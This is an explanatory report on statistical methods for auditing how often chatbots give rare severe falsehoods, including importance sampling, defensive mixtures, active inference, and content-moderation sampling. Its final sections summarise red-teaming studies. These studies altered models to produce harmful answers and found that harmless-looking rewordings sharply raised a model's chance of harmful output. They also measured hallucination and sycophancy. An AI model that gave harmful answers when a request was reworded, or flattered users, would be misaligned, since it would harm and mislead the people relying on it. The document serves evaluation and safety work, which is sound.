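In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) look for a better way to choose the sample size than relying on the variance. They argue that the variance often far overstates how many draws are needed, and that estimating it from the sample is unreliable.

Their result uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a rare event, the relevant distributions are the auditor's q and the distribution of severe falsehoods in ordinary use. At a query with a severely false answer, the ratio between the two is

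$$\rho(x)=\frac{p(x)/\mu}{q(x)}=\frac{w(x)}{\mu}$$

The divergence D is the average of ln ρ over the severe falsehoods in ordinary use. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, under certain conditions, the number of draws needed for the estimate to be close to the true rate, in relative terms, is roughly

$$n\approx e^{D}$$

Random sampling gives every query a weight of 1, so ρ is always 1/μ and the formula gives 3,333 draws, enough to find one severe falsehood on average. With fewer draws the estimate is useless, and a good estimate needs several times 3,333.

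The formula gives about 520 draws for the square-root split and 375 for the 90/9/1 split, which makes the worse design look better. This happens because D is an average, and the two-thirds of severe falsehoods in the high-risk group, where the 90/9/1 split makes ρ very small, outweigh the third that it makes very hard to find. Chatterjee and Diaconis's full theorem corrects for this with a term for how much ln ρ varies. The short formula works when ln ρ is nearly the same for almost all severe falsehoods, which they say is fairly common in large systems. That condition doesn't hold for three groups with such different weights.

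Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the average with an exact condition. They study a series of problems in which the event can become ever rarer while the number of draws changes. The estimate's relative error shrinks towards zero if and only if ρ/n does so for nearly all of the rare events that occur in ordinary use.

The ratio ρ/n equals w/(nμ), the amount a single find adds to the estimate as a fraction of the true rate. If one find can supply most of the estimate, the result depends on whether the sample includes it.

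| Risk group | Share of severe falsehoods in ordinary use | One find as a share of the true rate, square-root split | One find as a share of the true rate, 90/9/1 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 67% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Medium | 30% | 26% | 133% |
| Low | 3% | 167% | 5,333% |

With the 90/9/1 split, a third of all severe falsehoods are in groups where a single find would raise the estimate by more than the entire true rate, compared with a thirtieth with the square-root split. With random sampling, every find would raise the estimate by 67% of the true rate.

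Beh and colleagues also show that unless the expected number of finds grows without limit, there will always be some chance of finding nothing. But finding many isn't enough. The 90/9/1 split produces 45 finds on average, while the square-root split produces only 12.

An auditor can't calculate these shares exactly, because they depend on the unknown μ and on where the errors are. But with a rough guess at μ, the auditor can tell before sampling that a weight of 80 is dangerous with 5,000 draws.

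### Keeping some of the draws random

The usual protection is a defensive mixture, a proposal that reserves a fixed share λ of the draws for plain random sampling:

$$q_\lambda(x)=\lambda\,p(x)+(1-\lambda)\,q(x)$$

Since q_λ is always at least λp, no importance weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.2, the largest possible weight is 5. Liu, who credits the method to a 1995 paper by Hesterberg, recommends a λ between 0.1 and 0.5.

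The cap also limits the variance, because V can be at most 1/λ times its value under random sampling, however inaccurate the score is. For λ = 0.2, that limit is five times. The mixture also does little harm to a good design, because q_λ is never smaller than (1 − λ)q. With λ = 0.2, V can be at most 1.25 times its value without the mixture.

Applying λ = 0.2 to the 90/9/1 split changes the draws from 4,500, 450 and 50 to 3,620, 540 and 840. The weight of each falsehood found in the low-risk group falls from 80 to 4.8, and the design goes from 3.3 times worse than random sampling to about 1.5 times better.

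| Random share, λ | Largest possible weight | Random sampling's variance divided by the design's: square-root split | The same: 90/9/1 split | Audits that find errors only in the high-risk group, 90/9/1 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 3.8 | 0.3 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 70% |

Reserving a fifth of the draws increases the variance of the square-root split by only 4%. The protection is worth that increase, since a real auditor doesn't know whether the score is good enough to trust.

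The last column shows that with λ = 0.2, three audits in four still find severe falsehoods only in the high-risk group. These audits typically report a rate of about 0.020%, with an interval that excludes 0.03%. The mixture makes the rare, very high estimates much less extreme, but 540 medium-risk draws are too few to reliably find severe falsehoods that occur once in 2,000 answers. The auditor also needs a better split and an interval that allows for groups in which no severe falsehoods were found.

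### Adding a model's predictions

The methods so far use the score only to decide which answers to check. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, also put a model's predictions into the estimate. Let N be the number of queries in the log, m(x) the model's prediction for query x, and π(x) the probability that the auditor checks the answer. Let c be 1 for a checked answer and 0 for an unchecked one. The estimate is

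$$\hat\mu_A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m(x_i)+\frac{c_i}{\pi(x_i)}\bigl(f(x_i)-m(x_i)\bigr)\right]$$

The first term adds up the predictions for the whole log. The second corrects that total using the checked answers, each weighted by one over its chance of selection. Suppose the predictions add up to 240 severe falsehoods in a million answers. If the weighted checks suggest that this total is 60 too low, the estimate becomes 300, or 0.03%.

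The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as π is above zero wherever the model could be wrong. Good predictions make the corrections small, which lowers the variance. The best π is proportional to the square root of the prediction's expected squared error. If the model predicts zero for everything, the expected squared error is g, and this reduces to the square-root rule.

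Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, estimating how many Americans approved of Joe Biden's political messaging from as few survey answers as possible. For the same precision, their method needed over 85% fewer answers than a plain random sample, and about 25% fewer than a random sample that also used the model's predictions. Most of the benefit therefore came from the predictions, not from choosing whom to ask. In a study of age and income in US census data, the corresponding reductions were about 80% and over 60%.

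An auditor looking for severe falsehoods is unlikely to get such savings from predictions. For yes-or-no questions, Zrnic and Candès use the most likely answer as the prediction. Even in the high-risk group, 99% of answers contain no severe falsehood, so a model based only on the group rates would predict zero for all one million queries, and its predictions would add nothing. Using the probability g as the prediction instead would change the expected squared error from g to g(1 − g), which lowers the variance by 1% in the high-risk group and by less elsewhere. Predictions help only if the model can identify individual answers that are more likely than not to be severely false.

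Their practical sampling rule for yes-or-no questions doesn't suit rare events either. It makes π proportional to the model's uncertainty, which they define as twice the probability of the less likely answer. For a rare event, this uncertainty is 2g, so the auditor would sample in proportion to risk and get essentially the same variance as with random sampling.

But Zrnic and Candès also recommend mixing their rule with random sampling, and they use half of each by default when the model learns during data collection. In the running example, this mixture gives 1,717 high-risk draws, 1,200 medium and 2,083 low, and the variance is about three times lower than with random sampling. Neither half would bring any gain alone, but the mixture works because the random half covers the low-risk queries and the other half covers the high-risk ones.

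Poor predictions can make targeted sampling worse than random sampling. When Zrnic and Candès trained the Pew model on only ten people's answers, choosing whom to ask by the model's uncertainty could give wider intervals than choosing at random. Retraining the model after every 100 new answers fixed this. For Biden's approval, retraining required about 40% fewer answers than never retraining, and about 30% fewer than random sampling with the same poor model.

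### When the scores can't be trusted

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) addresses the problem of wrong answers to which a model assigns very low uncertainty. The auditor will rarely check these answers, and when a check does find an error, that answer gets a huge weight.

Li and colleagues choose a point between the targeted rule and random sampling. One option is the straight-line mixture used above. They prefer a geometric path, which multiplies powers of the two sets of probabilities:

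$$\pi_\rho(x)\;\propto\;\pi(x)^{1-\rho}\,\pi_{\text{random}}(x)^{\rho}$$

Here ρ is a number from 0 (fully targeted) to 1 (fully random). If the targeted rule is proportional to risk, the halfway point is the square-root rule. This may help explain why the geometric path did best of the three that Li and colleagues compared on the Pew data. Unlike the straight-line mixture, the geometric path doesn't cap the weights. A query with a targeted probability of zero also stays at zero at every point short of fully random sampling.

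To choose ρ, the auditor checks an initial batch of answers, uses them to estimate how large the model's errors are for different queries, and picks the ρ with the lowest estimated variance. Since the error estimates may be wrong, Li and colleagues instead pick the ρ with the best worst-case performance when the estimates can be off by up to a chosen total amount. The less reliable the estimates seem, the closer the result is to random sampling.

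On the Pew survey, ordinary targeted sampling did much worse than random sampling when the initial batch was small. The robust version was never worse than either. Li and colleagues also tested the robust version on text labelled by GPT-4o, including news headlines that might contain misinformation, using GPT-4o's stated confidence in each label. GPT-4o was often overconfident, and relying on its confidence alone often produced wide intervals. The robust version was essentially never worse than random or ordinary targeted sampling, and sometimes much better than both. The mathematical guarantee holds only for large samples, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen error allowance can put the sampling too close to random or too far from it.

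*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) uses the data to set the whole relationship between an item's uncertainty score and its probability of being checked. OPAL fits a smooth curve from score to probability, choosing the curve that gives the lowest estimated variance within the budget. Because the curve is smooth, items with similar scores get similar probabilities, which makes the design less sensitive to an error in any one score than it would be if each item's probability were set separately.

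Ma and Candès tested OPAL on chest X-rays from 19,596 patients, comparing the odds of an enlarged heart in people above and below 40. The effective sample size was nearly three times the number of expert-labeled X-rays. They also ran a harder test on 932 breast cancer images, using a classifier that missed many cases of an aggressive subtype. Sampling in proportion to uncertainty gave an effective sample size about equal to the number of labels, so combining predictions with targeted sampling produced no gain. OPAL still produced some gain, especially with larger budgets.

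In a simulation with one large group and one small, noisy one, OPAL's effective sample size with about 2,000 labels was 3,500 with the true uncertainties and 2,750 with estimated ones. With estimated uncertainties, both random sampling with predictions and sampling in proportion to uncertainty did worse than ignoring the predictions. Ma and Candès also found that adding random draws often helped proportional sampling considerably, but that OPAL usually needed few or none.

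These outcomes were far more common than severe falsehoods. A third of the X-ray patients had an enlarged heart, and 17% of the breast cancer patients had the aggressive subtype. Robust sampling and OPAL both need examples of the model's errors to decide where to sample, and a small pilot would rarely contain a severe falsehood. An auditor could tune either method on plain falsehoods, but would have to assume that severe ones follow the same pattern. If severe falsehoods get the same scores as harmless queries, the curve can't sample them more often, because it gives every query with the same score the same chance of a check.

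## How much precision has targeted sampling gained in practice?

YouTube and Pinterest both sample by risk score to measure prohibited content, and both have published some of their gains. Liu reports that combining sampling by risk score with post-stratification at YouTube more than tripled the number of rule-breaking videos in the sample and narrowed the interval around the estimated rate by more than 30%.

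An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. If targeting narrows it by a fraction d, each label is worth

$$m=\frac{1}{(1-d)^2}$$

labels from a random sample. With d = 0.3, m is about 2, so YouTube can review half as many videos for the same precision. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which compares methods for choosing what to label, uses the same conversion: when each label is worth 1.5 random ones, the saving is about a third.

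Finding three times as many violations could have narrowed the interval by 42% if every violation in the sample had the same weight. Liu doesn't give the violation rate or the number of videos reviewed, and says the gain depends on how well the classifier separates good videos from bad ones.

### Pinterest's daily samples

Pinterest has run its system every day for more than a year. Each item's sampling weight is essentially its number of views multiplied by its risk score. Dobi and colleagues compare this with sampling by views alone, using the same number of labels. In three policy areas, the targeted samples contained 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations.

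They don't publish the corresponding interval widths, and the violation rates are confidential, but they give the smallest week-to-week change that each policy area can reliably detect. In one area, 10,000 labels a day are enough to detect a 5% change. By their formula, this requires a daily standard error of about 3.3% of the rate, which takes at least about 800 violations in the sample under any weighting scheme. Dividing the violating share of the sample by that area's 10.8-fold lift gives a violation rate of at least 0.8% of views. The same calculation gives minimums of about 0.2% and 0.05% for the other two areas. These figures are rough because the published settings are only representative, but all three are above the 0.03% in the running example.

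Dobi and colleagues use a simulation to show what targeting does to the interval. They created 300,000 artificial items, 0.5% of which broke the rules, and gave a small share of the items far more views than the rest. Risk scores averaged 0.8 for violations and 0.2 for everything else. They then drew 10,000 items 500 times under each design:

| Sampling weight | Violations as a share of the sample | Interval width compared with views alone |
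|---|---|---|
| Views alone | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| Views × score | 1.9% | 0.54 |
| Views × score, moderately degraded | 1.2% | 0.69 |
| Views × score, severely degraded | 0.8% | 0.88 |
| Views × score to the fourth power | 20% | 1.57 |

Sampling with the score narrowed the interval by 46%, so each label gave as much precision as 3.4 labels sampled without it. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score and 57% wider than with no score, even though violations made up a fifth of the sample.

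To simulate an outdated classifier, Dobi and colleagues made the scores of violations and harmless items overlap more. The interval widened by 27% with moderate overlap and 63% with severe overlap, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. Even the severely degraded score was slightly better than using no score. The usual effective sample size, calculated from the weights alone, barely changed even as the interval widened, so Pinterest also monitors the number of violations found.

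Cheap labels probably matter more to Pinterest than targeted sampling does. Its language-model labeller costs about 95% less per label than human review, so the same budget buys 20 times as many labels. That is enough to narrow an interval by 78%, although the model's mistakes can distort the estimate when violations are rare.

### Why more finds may not mean more precision

Sampling by the fourth power of the score failed in the simulation largely because of the estimator. Dobi and colleagues use the ratio form, whose denominator includes the weights of harmless items. With the fourth power, an item that scores 0.05 is 65,536 times less likely to be drawn than one that scores 0.8 and has the same number of views. If such an item is drawn, its large weight inflates the denominator and lowers the estimate. By a rough calculation from the published settings, dividing by the known total number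 of views instead would have made the fourth power's interval about half as wide as the plain score's.

But that would not help with violations that have very low scores. Suppose that the auditor samples in proportion to views times score and knows the total number of views. Let s̄ be the average score across all views, and let the subscript v mark an average across views of violations only. Then, compared with sampling by views alone,

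$$\text{finds are multiplied by }\frac{\bar s_v}{\bar s},\qquad \text{variance is multiplied by }\bar s\cdot\overline{\left(\frac{1}{s}\right)}_{\!v}$$

The number of finds depends on the average score of the violations, which a few low scores hardly change. The variance depends on the average of one divided by the score, which a few low scores can dominate. In this invented example, the average score is 0.08, and each violation scores either 0.9 or 0.01:

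| Share of violations that score 0.01 | Violations found, compared with views alone | Interval width, compared with views alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.3 times as many | 70% narrower |
| 5% | 10.7 times as many | 30% narrower |
| 10% | 10.1 times as many | 6% narrower |
| 15% | 9.6 times as many | 13% wider |

All four designs find around ten times as many violations, so that count doesn't show whether a design is very good or harmful. Pinterest's production lifts of 6 to 11.4 would narrow the interval by 59–70% if all the violations found had equal weights, but the actual gain could be much smaller. The simulation achieved a 46% reduction out of a possible 49% because very few of its violations had low scores. Real classifiers are more likely to miss a new kind of violation altogether.

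### When violations are rarer still

Targeting can achieve little with a small labelling budget, as Facebook's figures show. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) considers policies that 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 items violate. Facebook could label about 1,000 items a day for each policy. Even with careful selection, on many days the labellers might find no violations, so the company reported an upper limit on the violation rate for these policies.

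Pooling results over 30 days, the longest period that Facebook's experts considered useful for spotting changes, gives about 30,000 labels. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a random sample of that size would contain 0.3 violations on average. A tenfold lift like Pinterest's would raise the average to three, but the standard error would still be at least 58% of the rate.

Facebook also removes the most obvious violations, or sends them for human review, before measuring what remains. The same classifier scores guide both this filtering and the sampling used for measurement, so the remaining violations tend to be those the classifier is worst at detecting. A chatbot developer that blocks answers with high risk scores would create the same problem for an auditor who used those scores to choose a sample.

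### Using one sample many times

Pinterest also reuses its daily samples in product experiments. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts content into buckets by risk score and uses the daily samples to estimate the rate of a given type of content in each bucket. For each version of the site in an experiment, the system multiplies those rates by the share of views in each bucket, which requires no new labels. The system covers about 100 experiments a day, and more than 20 times as many versions of the site as separate labelling could on the same budget.

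In roughly 300 checks, the system's 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. But the system overstated the effect when Pinterest filtered out high-scoring content. It estimated falls of 27% and 36% in the two filtered categories, compared with 19% and 24% from direct labelling.

The method assumes that the error rate within each bucket stays the same. An auditor might accept that assumption when comparing two groups of users of the same chatbot, but it would be much harder to defend when comparing two versions of the model, because a new version may change the error rate in every bucket.

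### Active testing of language models

Researchers have also used active testing to try to reduce the number of labels needed to score language models on benchmarks. A cheaper model, called the surrogate, helps choose which questions to label, and a formula corrects for the bias this selection introduces.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used the following procedure:

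1. Label a few random examples and put them in the surrogate's prompt, so that it learns the task without further training.
2. Have the surrogate and the model under test predict the answer to every unlabelled item.
3. Sample items one at a time, favouring those where the surrogate's predictions suggest that the tested model will do badly.
4. Label the sampled items and use weights to estimate the tested model's average score on the whole set.

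The experiments used the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, and the smaller Gemma 3. The main tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews and financial news, separating subjective sentences from objective ones, and recognising hate speech. The score was the log loss, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. Compared with uniform random sampling, the method reduced the squared error of the estimate by 32% on average, and usually by 25–50%. Random sampling would need about 1.5 times as many labels to match the average result.

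The surrogate could be much smaller than the model it helped test. The 7-billion-parameter Llama worked well as a surrogate for the 70-billion-parameter version, even when Berrada and colleagues chose items using only the smaller model's uncertainty. Choosing items this way avoids running the larger model on all of them. The gains were less reliable on MMLU, a harder set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, where the surrogates were also weaker.

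The method did badly on film reviews when the larger Llama served as its own surrogate. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 reviews where the model had given the labelled answer the lowest probability and found that 75% of the labels were wrong. Removing reviews with very high losses fixed the problem. The surrogate and the tested model had probably agreed confidently on most of these reviews, so the method rarely selected them, and each one it did select had both a large weight and a large loss. The problem did not occur with the weaker surrogate.

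Liu and colleagues adapted active testing to models that write out their answers. Weighting individual questions had failed, so they sampled within groups:

1. The surrogate answers every question ten times.
2. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and semantic entropy divides the rest into four groups of equal size.
3. Each group gets labels according to its size and how often the surrogate contradicts itself there.
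4. Labellers check random questions within each group, and the estimate combines the groups by size.

Step 3 includes a large constant to guard against a misleading surrogate, so the rule can never sample one group much more than 1.7 times as heavily as another. By comparison, the square-root rule in the running example samples the high-risk group 28 times as heavily as the low-risk one.

Liu and colleagues used smaller models from the Qwen family as surrogates for larger ones, and GPT-5.4 Nano as a surrogate for GPT-5.4. Their four benchmarks covered academic knowledge, graduate-level science and questions about images. With 70 labels, the method's mean squared error was up to 28% lower than uniform sampling's. They also counted the labels each method needed to reach the same error:

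| Benchmark | Labels with uniform sampling | Labels with active testing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (images) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving was 22.9%. Liu and colleagues also tested the ideal split of labels between the groups, which requires labels for every question. On MMLU-Redux, the ideal split reduced the mean squared error by 17%, their method reduced it by 16%, and giving each group labels in proportion to its size reduced it by 9%. With these groups, a better split could therefore have reduced the error by only about one more percentage point.

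Larger savings are possible when many other models have already answered the same questions. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) use those past results to predict which questions a new model will get wrong. Their method needed up to five times fewer queries than uniform sampling for the same interval width. An auditor has no comparable history for most logged queries, because nobody has checked other models' answers to them.

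### Do rare errors allow larger gains?

Targeted sampling can save fewer labels when errors are common. Suppose a model gets half the questions on a benchmark wrong 10% of the time and the other half wrong 50% of the time. Even the best split of labels between the two halves saves only 24% of them compared with random sampling, close to the savings that Liu and colleagues measured. The saving is small because questions with a 10% chance of error still contribute a good deal of uncertainty. When errors are rare, a small part of the data can be hundreds of times as risky as the rest, which is why the square-root split in the running example saves 74% of the labels.

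Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, provide a direct comparison by testing one approach on classifiers with very different error rates. They used importance sampling alone and then within groups, with each group's share of the labels fixed in proportion to its size. The last two columns give the number of random labels that each targeted label was worth:

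| Task | Error rate | Labels | Importance sampling alone | Importance sampling within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 2.46% | 50 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Handwritten digits (smaller set) | 3.78% | 80 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Small photographs | 18.8% | 200 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Loan default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

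The two tasks with the rarest errors gained the most precision, and those with the most common errors gained little. But the datasets also differ in how well the classifier's score predicts mistakes, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. These results were also selected from a larger set of configurations, and an auditor can't try many designs and keep the best.

Kim and colleagues' results on mathematics problems they generated suggest that the gain from targeting depends more on how concentrated the failures are than on how rare they are. They measured savings in model runs instead of labels. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, targeting gained nothing on a problem that the model got wrong 2.59% of the time. On a problem with an error rate of 0.033%, close to the running example's, targeting needed about five to nine times fewer runs than uniform sampling. The largest gain, 156-fold,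 came on a problem with an error rate above 0.033%, where a single number in the question accounted for 81% of the failures. That gain depended on scoring the majority vote of 16 answers and almost disappeared with four.

The main results look like this on a common scale:

| Evidence | How common the errors were | Random labels that each targeted label is worth | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, in production | Rare (rate not published) | More than 2 | More than 50% |
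| Pinterest, in simulation | 0.5% | 3.4 | 71% |
| Active testing with Llama and Gemma | Common | 1.5 | 32% |
| Active testing with Qwen and GPT-5.4 | Common | 1.2–1.4 | 15–28% |
| Running example, square-root split | 0.03% | 3.8 | 74% |

The platforms' results are more relevant to severe falsehoods because prohibited content is also rare. But the platforms also have good classifiers, which can learn from years of labelled violations. An auditor may have only a few dozen falsehoods to train a classifier on, almost none of them severe.

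A risk score that separated the groups less well would remove most of the gain. Suppose the three risk groups in the running example had severe-falsehood rates of 0.3%, 0.06% and 0.0165%. The overall rate would still be 0.03%, and the high-risk group's rate would still be ten times the average. But with the best split, each label would be only as informative as 1.2 random ones, so the same precision would take 17% fewer labels than random sampling, instead of 74% fewer.

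### Has anyone done this for severe falsehoods?

No published study appears to apply the full procedure, from risk scoring to reweighting, to severe falsehoods in real chatbot traffic.

Several studies cover parts of the problem of estimating rare, severe AI falsehoods. YouTube and Pinterest sample real traffic, but they look for prohibited content, which a reviewer can usually recognise without checking whether a claim is true. OpenAI has used random samples to estimate how often its models produce forbidden content in real conversations. Kim and colleagues study rare wrong answers, but only on generated mathematics problems that a computer can mark. The other recent work described in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* mostly estimates how often a model gives a rare output to a fixed prompt or to random inputs.

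The 74% saving in the running example therefore shows what a good risk score could achieve, but nobody has yet shown that an auditor can build one that good for severe falsehoods. A random pilot of practical size would contain too few severe falsehoods to test the score.

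## What have experiments on language models' rarest outputs shown?

A risk score helps only if some queries are much likelier than others to produce a severe falsehood, which isn't guaranteed. Severe falsehoods may be rare because only a few queries trigger them, nearly every time, or because a query triggers one in only a tiny share of the model's possible answers. Researchers have studied both kinds of rarity in experiments, some with events as rare as one in a billion.

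### Rare queries and rare answers

Two models can have the same population rate of 0.03% for different reasons. One always answers the same 300 of the million logged queries with a severe falsehood and never fails on the rest. The other has a 0.03% chance of failing on every query. If an auditor picks a query at random and checks one answer, the chance of finding a severe falsehood is 0.03% for either model. A random sample of 5,000 queries with one answer each therefore finds 1.5 severe falsehoods on average, with the same standard error for both models, so the auditor can estimate the rate without knowing which kind of rarity the model has.

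Checking several answers per query breaks this symmetry. Let g(x) be the probability that query x gets a severe falsehood, and suppose the auditor checks m answers to each of n random queries. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(g)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[g(1-g)]}{m}\right)$$

Extra answers shrink only the second term. If the auditor spreads 5,000 checks over 500 queries with ten answers each, the variance stays the same for the second model but rises tenfold for the first, because nine of every ten checks repeat what the auditor already knows. For a fixed number of checks, repeated answers never improve the estimate of the population rate.

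Checking several answers to the same query can help when the further answers are cheap to check. Suppose that checking one answer costs $86, with $70 for looking up the facts and $16 for comparing the answer with them, and that the facts need looking up only once per query. If 3,000 of the million queries each fail one time in ten, checking six answers per query gives the same precision as checking one, for about half the money. But if 300 queries always fail instead, checking six nearly doubles the cost of reaching the same precision.

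The distinction also matters for targeting, which can't help if every query is equally likely to fail. In Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiments, targeting helped more when majority votes were taken over more answers, which left mostly persistent mistakes. For one model and one type of problem, targeting cut the number of runs by a factor of 3.7 with votes over four answers and 16.4 with votes over 16. Some of the persistent mistakes were surprisingly simple, such as when the open model gpt-oss-20b calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

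### Searching for rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often three tiny transformers would output a particular token (a word or piece of a word) across random input strings. Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and these had one, two and four layers. Each model read a short random string and predicted the next token. It always chose the token it scored highest, so its output depended only on the string.

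The strings came from eight sources, such as random hexadecimal characters, scraps of Python code and Spanish words. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion strings from each source through each model to get the true probabilities. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. A random sample of that size would miss even the most common target more than half the time.

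Two of the methods used importance sampling guided by the model's gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would raise the target's score. One method treated each position in the string separately. It repeatedly drew new strings and updated the probabilities at each position to favour tokens that raised the target's score. It could miss combinations, such as a target that appears only when the last two tokens match. The other method took a random walk through whole strings, replacing one token at a time and favouring changes that raised that score. The position-by-position method did better on smaller models, and the random walk did better on larger ones.

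The two rival methods used extrapolation, so they did not need a string that triggers the target. They recorded the model's activations or scores on random strings, fitted a probability distribution to them, and used it to calculate how likely the target was to have the highest score. The better method split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, which are realistic only if the two parts are independent. The simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

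Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods, and the bell-curve method was barely better than guessing the same number every time. Wu and Hilton still argue for more work on extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a trigger, an input that produces the rare output. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code, of its input. Finding an input that gives one particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

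Importance sampling also needs the exact probability of every string it draws. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently with a known probability, so they could multiply these probabilities to get the string's. A query log supplies probabilities only for the queries it contains, which excludes any new ones that a search invents. Wu and Hilton suggest drawing inputs from a separate text-generating model, which gives every text a probability, but the resulting rate would describe that model's queries rather than those of real users.

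*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* revisited the same benchmark in 2026. For the rarest tokens, the two search methods often found no triggering string and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted for such zeros with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A search that finds nothing is also weaker evidence of rarity than a random sample with no failures. The rule of three works because random sampling draws every failure at its natural rate, whereas a search may never reach the strings that trigger one.

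The better extrapolation method, by contrast, overestimates probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. The 2026 paper therefore proposes a form of splitting, which breaks a rare event into stages. A one-in-a-million event can become six stages that each have a one-in-ten chance. At each stage, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and continues from those copies.

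Splitting's estimates were centred closer to the truth but varied more from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, splitting did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the older extrapolation method did best because it tends to overestimate. Someone deciding whether a medical chatbot is safe to release might therefore prefer extrapolation.

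### Rare answers to a single query

The unknown p is not a problem when estimating how often a language model gives a rare answer, because the model assigns a probability to every token it writes. Anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely the model was to write a given answer.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first tested whether rare answers matter by putting 313 harmful requests to five open models. When each model answered once, always choosing its most probable token, between 0.3% and 17% of the requests produced a harmful answer, depending on the model. With 10,000 random answers per request, between 18% and 99.5% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74%.

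To avoid drawing 10,000 answers each time, researchers sampled from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often, then used importance weights to correct the estimate. Their estimates generally matched the brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 answers were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

Altering the model more strongly produces more failures but also makes the weights less equal, a trade-off that risk scores share. An answer's weight is the product of one factor per token, so small differences compound. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction at each of 500 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 145. Angell and colleagues limit this effect by blending the altered model with the original, much as a defensive mixture blends targeted draws with random ones.

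Angell and colleagues also applied the method to hallucination, using 20 leading questions and two open models, with a third model as judge. Another 20 questions tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. At every sample size, the weighted estimates were at least as accurate as those from direct sampling. The benefit was greater for sycophancy because it was much rarer than hallucination on these questions. They deliberately chose questions likely to cause these failures, because ordinary questions would produce made-up answers too rarely to check the method against brute-force sampling.

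Rewording a request can greatly change these probabilities. Angell and colleagues generated 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording. An auditor who measures the error rate for one phrasing of a medical question therefore can't assume that other phrasings have the same rate. A log of real questions at least contains the wordings people use, in the proportions they use them.

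*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studies much rarer events. For probabilities below one in 10 million, it reports an average efficiency gain of more than 800-fold over direct sampling. This result comes from controlled tests on small models, where the researchers could verify the true probabilities.

### Sampling from the original model only

Liu and colleagues' Weighted Ensemble method works without altering the model. The model writes many answers in parallel, and the method pauses it at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then generates more continuations from the groups that seem more likely to fail and fewer from the others.

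Suppose there are eight unfinished answers, each with a weight of 1/8, and one looks more likely than the others to end in failure. The method might make four copies of that answer, each with a weight of 1/32, and keep four of the other seven at random, each with a weight of 7/32. The weights still add up to 1. If one of the four copies ends in failure, it adds 1/32 to the estimate. The estimate is right on average even if the grouping is useless, though a poor grouping makes it noisier.

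Liu and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, using an opening that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version was as precise as direct sampling with 2.2 times as many samples. It found no toxic story in about 3% of runs, whereas direct sampling would find none in 84%. As with Pinterest's samples, precision improved much less than the chance of finding something. When guided only by the toxicity of the unfinished story, the method was 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling. The better versions first grouped stories by the model's activations, which can show signs of toxicity before any toxic text appears.

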